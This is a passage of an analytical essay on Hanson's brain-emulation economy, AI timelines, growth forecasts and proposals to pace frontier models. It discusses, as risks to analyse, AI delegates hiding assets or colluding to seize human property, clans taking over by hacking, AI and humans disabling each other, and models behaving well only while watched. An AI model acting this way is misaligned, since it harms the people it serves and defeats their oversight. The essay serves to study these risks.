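Ownership is the most urgent question. Hanson told Klein that everyone should have assets or insurance to cover their needs in this scenario. If output doubled every month, a fund set up six months late would need 64 times as much money to buy the same share of the economy.

Governments would also have to decide who could claim support. In his talk, Hanson points out that a basic income that included emulations would run out of money once they made enough copies of themselves. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue more generally that present human norms won't always suit digital minds. Unlimited copying would also make one vote per person unworkable.

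The legal status of emulations matters for human safety as well as their own. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson says emulations could be illegal but tolerated, enslaved, or free but subject to eviction or repossession if they didn't pay their bills. He says his economic conclusions don't depend much on which is most common, but the retiree argument does, because it assumes that emulations have savings and rights to protect. Slaves would own nothing, so they would have little reason to defend property law.

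Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to make a related case about AI systems. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, even though a conflict would severely damage both. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. Similar rights would give emulations something to lose in a conflict with humans.

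Some decisions about scanning could not be undone by a later court ruling, because Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. The first people scanned would therefore have to be volunteers who expected not to be enslaved as emulations. Demand would soon grow for young, flexible minds, perhaps even those of five-year-olds, and Hanson foresees conflict with people who object to destructive scans of children.

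Shared institutions are easier to keep than to introduce halfway through the transition. In *Human Legacies*, Hanson argues that emulations would fit into existing firms, professions and nations more easily than other kinds of robot would, so work on those institutions today could have lasting effects. He also advises against fighting the transition region by region, because emulations who succeeded even though humans opposed them might resent that opposition.

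Computer security would protect human property more directly, since most of that property would exist as records on computers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time. They add that it would be more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal.

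Contracts and laws would also need to define "year". Suppose an emulation manages a human's investments for an annual fee of 1 per cent, in an economy that doubles monthly. The owner barely notices the fee if it is charged once per calendar year. But if it is charged for each of the manager's subjective years, the manager takes it 1,000 times in one calendar year, and the owner ends up with 82 per cent less money than at the start, even though the economy has grown 4,096-fold. Deadlines for lawsuits raise the same problem.

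### Delegating to emulations

Humans couldn't follow events in an emulation city closely enough to manage their own affairs there, but emulations could do so for them by watching markets, guarding computers, arguing cases and drafting detailed rules. Emulations could also do research that humans had no time for. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, notes that the United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. At 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead would give emulations 4,000 years to work on safety. She mainly had research on safe artificial intelligence in mind, but emulations could also use the time to design laws that protect humans.

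She also warns that a world with emulations is unstable. One clan could take over economically or by hacking, and a government could control its workers' goals by repeatedly restoring them to a saved state. Even carefully chosen delegates would have interests of their own. *3. Uploading* argues that a perfectly trustworthy agent would want only what was best for the people it served, and that not even very good parents are that selfless. An emulation of an honest lawyer would still want money, status and a comfortable retirement.

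Humans could select delegates for loyalty, as in Shulman's superorganisms, or bind them with contracts. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson prefers contracts, property rights and trade. Emulations could agree to the terms of their copies' lives before being copied, and he suspects that selecting for extreme loyalty would make them somewhat less mentally agile. A human could therefore hire a copy that had agreed in advance to serve for a fixed time and then hand over its records.

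A contract helps only if someone enforces it. A typical emulation would work for 19 subjective years between weekly meetings with its human client. If the client took another week to dismiss it, it would have 19 more years to hide assets or find allies. It would be safer if an emulation's authority expired automatically instead of lasting until humans withdrew it, and inspectors from rival clans could check the accounts in the meantime. These inspectors would expose a theft by one clan, but they would be little use if all the clans agreed to divide human property among themselves.

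## If AI software arrives before brain emulation

An emulated lawyer would have a human lawyer's weaknesses, so clients would at least know what to watch for. That familiarity depends on whether emulations or AI software comes first. Hanson's 2016 scenario assumes that emulations arrive while AI software, which developers build or train rather than copy from a brain, is still far behind. In the outline on his book's website, he expects such software to be less than halfway to human-level ability at that point. The economy would then double many times before software caught up.

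At the end of 2026, AI software is far ahead of brain emulation, so the era will probably not begin as Hanson described. Some of the forecast doesn't depend on which technology comes first, because a firm can copy a trained program as easily as an emulated brain. But much of what made the forecast reassuring depends on brain emulation coming first.

### The survey behind the assumption

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and returned to a conference in his old field in 2012. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27 per cent of its sentences as true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that in twenty years his part of the field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability. He then asked other experienced researchers the same question, and some of their answers follow.

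| Field | Year asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5 per cent | none |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10 per cent | none |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20 per cent | not given |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1 per cent | faster |
| Early stages of vision | 2014 | 5 per cent | slower |
| Analysis of large datasets | 2015 | 5 per cent | faster for 2 to 3 years |
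| Language | 2016 | 10 per cent | faster for 5 years |
| Robotics | 2016 | 5 per cent | faster for 5 years |

A subfield that covers 5 per cent of the distance to human level every twenty years needs 400 years to get there, or 200 years at 10 per cent. Hanson's book therefore estimates that half of the subfields will reach human level in two to four centuries, and that broadly capable AI will take longer. He thought emulation could be ready within about a century, so he expected it to come first.

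The calculation assumes a steady pace, but all four researchers who reported acceleration answered in 2014 or later, which casts doubt on that assumption. A field that covered 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years would need another 380 years at the same pace, but only about 29 if its pace doubled every five years.

The choice of experts mattered too. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares Hanson's informal survey of about 15 people with a larger one that asked a similar question. Extrapolating from Hanson's survey gives 372 years until human-level AI, compared with 36 years for the larger survey. This extrapolation also assumes that AI reaches human level when the median subfield does, though a few subfields might be enough.

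Hanson's second argument, which he explained in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, concerned how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. If human-level AI depended on one big discovery, expected in about two centuries, it would have roughly a 1 in 200 chance of arriving in any year, including the next one. If it depended on thousands of small advances and the field was less than halfway there, an early arrival would be much less likely. Research does not seem very lumpy in any field, judging by citations, because the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. Hanson also pointed to earlier AI booms, when people were just as impressed by the latest demonstrations.

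AI has since advanced much faster than Hanson expected, and no single discovery put one team far ahead. His error is clearest in language. At the pace reported in 2013, software would have reached human level in language in about 2093, but current systems already translate, answer questions and write working programs from ordinary instructions. His argument about lumpiness was therefore more accurate about who would make the progress than about when it would come. His survey may also have been more accurate for robots' physical skills.

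### How long emulations would have had

Some readers accepted that emulations might come first but expected AI software to follow within hours, which would leave no emulation era to study. Hanson answered by measuring AI progress in doublings of the economy instead of years. If AI needs three centuries at today's pace, and the economy doubles every fifteen years, then AI needs twenty doublings. If emulations arrive halfway through, the remaining ten doublings take ten months, because the economy then doubles every month.

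He then considered two corrections. Researchers could inspect and experiment on emulated brains, which might speed up AI research relative to other innovation, though he thought by less than a factor of two. In the other direction, perhaps half of the growth would come from building more emulations, which would not advance innovation.

| Assumption | Doublings before AI catches up | Calendar time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
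|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps pace with other innovation | 10 | 10 months | 830 years |
| AI research goes twice as fast | 5 | 5 months | 420 years |
| Half of growth is just more emulations | 20 | 20 months | 1,700 years |

The result depends almost entirely on the 150 years that remain when emulations arrive. Monthly doubling is 180 times as fast as doubling every fifteen years, so by the same reasoning a fifteen-year gap shrinks to one month and a one-month gap to four hours.

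Critics also argued that a million brilliant emulations at a million times human speed could finish the research in a fraction of a second. Hanson replied that they would cost as much to run as a trillion human-speed workers, which the early emulation economy couldn't afford. He added that research progress seems to grow only with the square root of the number of researchers.

Even if progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, the emulation era could end quickly. To finish 150 years of research in one month, progress must be 1,800 times as fast, which takes 1,800², or about 3.2 million, times as many researchers. Hanson's critics counted a thousand researchers at any one time, so this would take 3.2 billion researchers, or 3.2 million emulations running at the typical speed. Starting with a hundred times as many researchers would raise the total to 320 million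 emulations, still fewer than the billions Hanson expects. His better defence is that most innovation comes from practice throughout the economy, not from formal research. AI research in 2026 gives some reason to doubt this for software, since much of it happens inside a few companies with large computers.

### Brain emulation at the end of 2026

Researchers have made progress on scanning. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simple simulation. When they stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons a fly needs to start feeding. It could not learn and left out the slower chemical signals that change an animal's mood and alertness.

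The ZAPBench project has recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and tests how well models predict the next half minute of that activity. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times as large as that sample.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* sorts the work needed for emulation into recording brain activity, mapping the wiring and building models that behave like the original. The models are the hardest to judge, because nobody knows how much detail they need. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human brain needs about 10^18 operations a second if simple models of firing neurons are enough. Detailed electrical models of each cell raise the estimate to 10^22, and tracking each cell's chemistry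 raises it to 10^25. They expected a million-dollar computer to reach these levels in 2019, 2033 and 2044 at the earliest.

Predictions about brain emulation have been too optimistic before. In 2009 the director of the Blue Brain Project said that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years, but nobody has built one, or even emulated the mind of a mouse. AI systems, by contrast, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they are more than halfway to human ability at work done on a computer.

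### Could emulations still matter if they come second?

In a later blog post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argues that the order of arrival matters less than he had thought. New technologies sometimes replace old ones almost completely, as asphalt replaced gravel on busy roads. More often the old ones survive for a long time, as wood has alongside steel. Complete replacement is more likely when the new technology rests on one simple idea and its uses are all alike. Because mental tasks and the programs that do them vary enormously, he expects brains and software each to keep the tasks they do best.

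Human brains are at a disadvantage against AI software because their hardware doesn't improve. Emulations wouldn't have this disadvantage, since they would run on the same computers as AI software. Hanson therefore expects them to win back many jobs that people had already lost to AI software. He also thinks brain software is unusually well integrated, whereas artificial software consists of separate modules, which makes it quicker to build but also quicker to decay.

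He now gives an 80 per cent chance that the book will be a useful guide, and this estimate does not assume that emulations come first. The post quotes the original estimate as at least 5 per cent, while Sandberg's review gives 10 per cent. He would still consider the book relevant if emulations earned only 10 per cent of world income at first.

Current AI weakens this argument, because a single model can write programs, draft contracts and prove theorems, whereas Hanson had in mind a varied collection of tools. Emulations and AI software may also need different amounts of the same hardware. A leading AI chip of the early 2020s performs about 10^15 operations a second, so running one emulation at human speed would take a thousand chips, even at the simplest level in the 2008 roadmap. If an AI worker of equal skill needs one chip, the emulation costs a thousand times as much to run. It would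 then find very few jobs in a market where competition keeps wages close to running costs.

AI could also help brain emulation arrive sooner by helping to trace neurons in brain scans and build the cell models. Emulation would then arrive when powerful computers were already plentiful, so emulations would be more likely to appear suddenly and in large numbers.

### Which parts of the forecast carry over

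The table sorts the main parts of the forecast by what happens to them if AI software does the work instead.

| Part of the forecast | With AI software |
|---|---|
| Workers are quick and cheap to copy | Carries over |
| Wages fall close to running costs | Carries over, once AI can do nearly all work |
| Factories, energy and construction limit growth | Carries over |
| Most mental work becomes automatable at once | Fails, because AI learns some tasks long before others |
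| Owners can save, restore and test workers | Carries over |
| Workers have human motives and expect to retire | Fails |
| Workers fit into existing professions and laws | Mostly fails |
| Minds resist redesign | Fails |

The parts of the forecast that still apply are mostly about growth. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson treats AI and emulations alike. Both can multiply very fast, so once they can replace nearly all human labour, wages should fall to what it costs to run an AI, well below what a person needs to live. The factory calculations also still apply, because they don't depend on the workers being human. However, growth should speed up less abruptly, because AI would automate the tasks that limit growth in Jones and Tonetti's model one after another instead of nearly all at once.

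If AI software arrives first, most of the forecast's reasons to expect that humans would be protected no longer hold. Hanson's comparison of humans with retirees fails because AI software has no old age to prepare for. Developers could give the software property and legal rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, but that would be a deliberate choice, and the software might not value property as people do.

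Even in 2016, the assumption that emulations would be hard to redesign was one of the book's least certain. In a review, Bayesian Investor doubted that emulations would stay opaque long enough for this to hold, or that they would live through many subjective centuries before anyone built AI from scratch. Trained software involves no such delay, because companies retrain their models and replace them with new ones several times a year. A developer can therefore try to train a fault out of every copy at once. But experience with one model is a less reliable guide to the next, whereas copies of an emulated accountant would have kept much the same character throughout the era.

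### The 2023 restatement and the replies

In March 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, *AI Risk Again* restated the forecast so that it no longer required emulations. Sometime in the next few centuries, the world economy would enter a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months or faster. The most likely cause was AI, either as emulations or in "more alien forms". Another transition to even faster growth might follow a year or two later.

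Hanson granted that AI not based on brains could be culturally more distant from humans. He expected some AI ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thought humans as a whole would be fine if each venture was only a small part of the world. He thought it was too early to work out how to control such systems, just as people in 1500 could have done little to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons.

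The reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether we can learn anything about the danger from AI by studying past growth. It gives the analogy of a 100-megaton bomb on New York: people would work out the bomb's effects to find out whether it would cause human extinction, rather than consult the history of economic transitions. The reply asks for a rule to determine when extrapolation applies, and argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could build a productive economy of its own, whatever happened in the human one.

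Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating rates and appealed only to uncertainty. He also argued that an AI's overwhelming intelligence could not explain why its owners failed to notice its growth, because the AI would have that intelligence only after growing.

Another commenter took up that point without assuming superintelligence, arguing that developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop training when a model reached them. Even if they stopped, they might find nothing obviously wrong and continue. Hanson trusted companies to notice problems because they watch their revenue closely, but the commenter replied that software is full of faults that never affect revenue. This criticism matters most for Hanson's claim that a decade leaves plenty of time for testing. A decade helps only if the tests measure the right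 thing, and a model that behaves well while its developers watch it would not reduce sales.

The following month, Hanson published the essay *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023). In the replies, one reader thought GPT-4 was already aligned with human values, because people had roughly chosen its values in training. Another objected to treating fear of AI as fear of "foom", a sudden leap by one system, since many worried researchers expect a slow transition.

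### Hanson's more recent views

Hanson has continued to present the emulation scenario, giving his *Age of Em* talk at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026. Some of his estimates of the time until human-level AI have shortened. In 2019 he expected it to take at least a century. A later conversation on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution covered the possibility of reaching it in 60 to 90 years, as well as a pause in innovation that could last several centuries.

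His emphasis has also changed. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he argues that people should think of AI as their descendants, and that a failure of human culture to keep evolving is a greater risk than an AI takeover. Someone can regard AI as a descendant and still lose everything to it, so this reassurance differs from the book's retirement comparison, which gave ordinary people a reason to expect that they would keep their property.

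His practical advice still applies if AI software comes first. *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* describes a way for workers to insure against losing their jobs to machines. An issuer buys a diversified fund and splits each share into two claims. Whoever holds the first claim gets the share if most jobs disappear by a certain date, and whoever holds the second gets it if they don't. Together the two claims are always worth exactly one share, so the issuer takes no risk.

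Suppose a share costs $100 and the first claim sells for $5. A worker who spends $1,000 gets 200 claims. If the jobs disappear, these turn into 200 shares, worth $20,000 at today's prices. Investors who think this unlikely buy the other claims for $95 each.

The event needs a careful definition. Hanson suggests a fall in the share of people in the labour force from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years, but workers would get nothing if the share stopped at 12 per cent or the fall took eleven years. The fund also has to grow with the new economy, because bonds would be nearly worthless beside assets that doubled every month.

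### Faster AI and slow economic growth

Hanson's timetable starts when economic growth clearly departs from its usual ups and downs. That has not happened, although AI is advancing quickly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They expect perhaps 4 or 5 per cent in advanced economies, because AI will take a long time to affect output.

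Moll and Imas are responding to much higher forecasts of economic growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 per cent or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to allow for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year.

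| Forecast | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5 per cent | 14 to 18 years |
| Amodei | 10 to 15 per cent | 5 to 7 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 30 per cent | 2.6 years |
| Douglas | 100 per cent | 1 year |
| Hanson's emulation era | 409,500 per cent | 1 month |

Even the boldest of the recent forecasts has the economy doubling in a year, while Hanson's has it doubling every month. On the cautious side, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that the great inventions of the past 150 years left long-run American growth at about 2 per cent a year. Growth stayed at that rate even though several of them made research more productive. The economist Anton Korinek, who leads research at Anthropic, is less confident that AI will follow this pattern. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports his warning that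 fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) separates how fast AI improves after it automates AI research from how long a given technology would then take to build, two questions that such forecasts often combine. Epoch finds very rapid improvement plausible. For the second question, it proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and how fast they run, and estimating the time or resources they would need. Total output is a poor substitute for this estimate because it doesn't show when AI will be able to build a particular weapon or emulate a brain.

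Computing power is one measurable input. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. That is twenty times as fast as the world economy doubles, but one-ninth as fast as Hanson's forecast. The estimate also covers only a single product, which the rest of the economy helps to make.

The evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research differs between companies. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Google DeepMind had reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building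 newer models was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

If both measurements are right, they matter for concentration as well as speed, but so far no company has pulled far ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the lead among publicly available models, and the best openly released Chinese models are some months behind. This fits Hanson's expectation of several competitors better than a takeover by one project. But these companies have kept up with each other in an economy that takes fifteen years to double, and a lead of the same length would matter far more in an economy that doubled every month.

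### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would slow the cycle in which AI helps to build better AI. One measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give people a chance to make corrections in every generation of models. The table shows how much else would grow during the wait.

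| What grows | In 60 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| World output, doubling every 15 years | 0.8 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 16 per cent | 26 per cent |
| World output, doubling every month | 3.9-fold | 7.8-fold |

The 90-day wait for a new model would last two or three doublings of Hanson's economy, but it would limit the ability of models, not economic output. Factories could keep building and existing models could keep working during that time. If the economy doubled every month, output could grow almost eightfold without any model becoming more capable. Today, by contrast, a new model can be far better than the last one while output hardly changes.

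Whether the wait is long enough depends on what people have to do during it. Two or three months could be enough to test a model, find a fault and agree to retrain it, but would not be enough to adopt a new law or treaty or to replace equipment that depended on the model. AI reviewers, preferably not copies of the model under review, could speed up the analysis.

Waiting also sacrifices more as growth speeds up. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that once AI drives most economic growth, stopping it will be like stopping technology itself, and compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880. Amodei's proposal is much narrower, delaying only one use of each new model. But if that use were the main source of a company's growth, a rival that ignored the rule could be up to eight times as large by the end of a single three-month wait. The rule would be easiest to establish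 while such a delay still made little difference to anyone's share of the economy.
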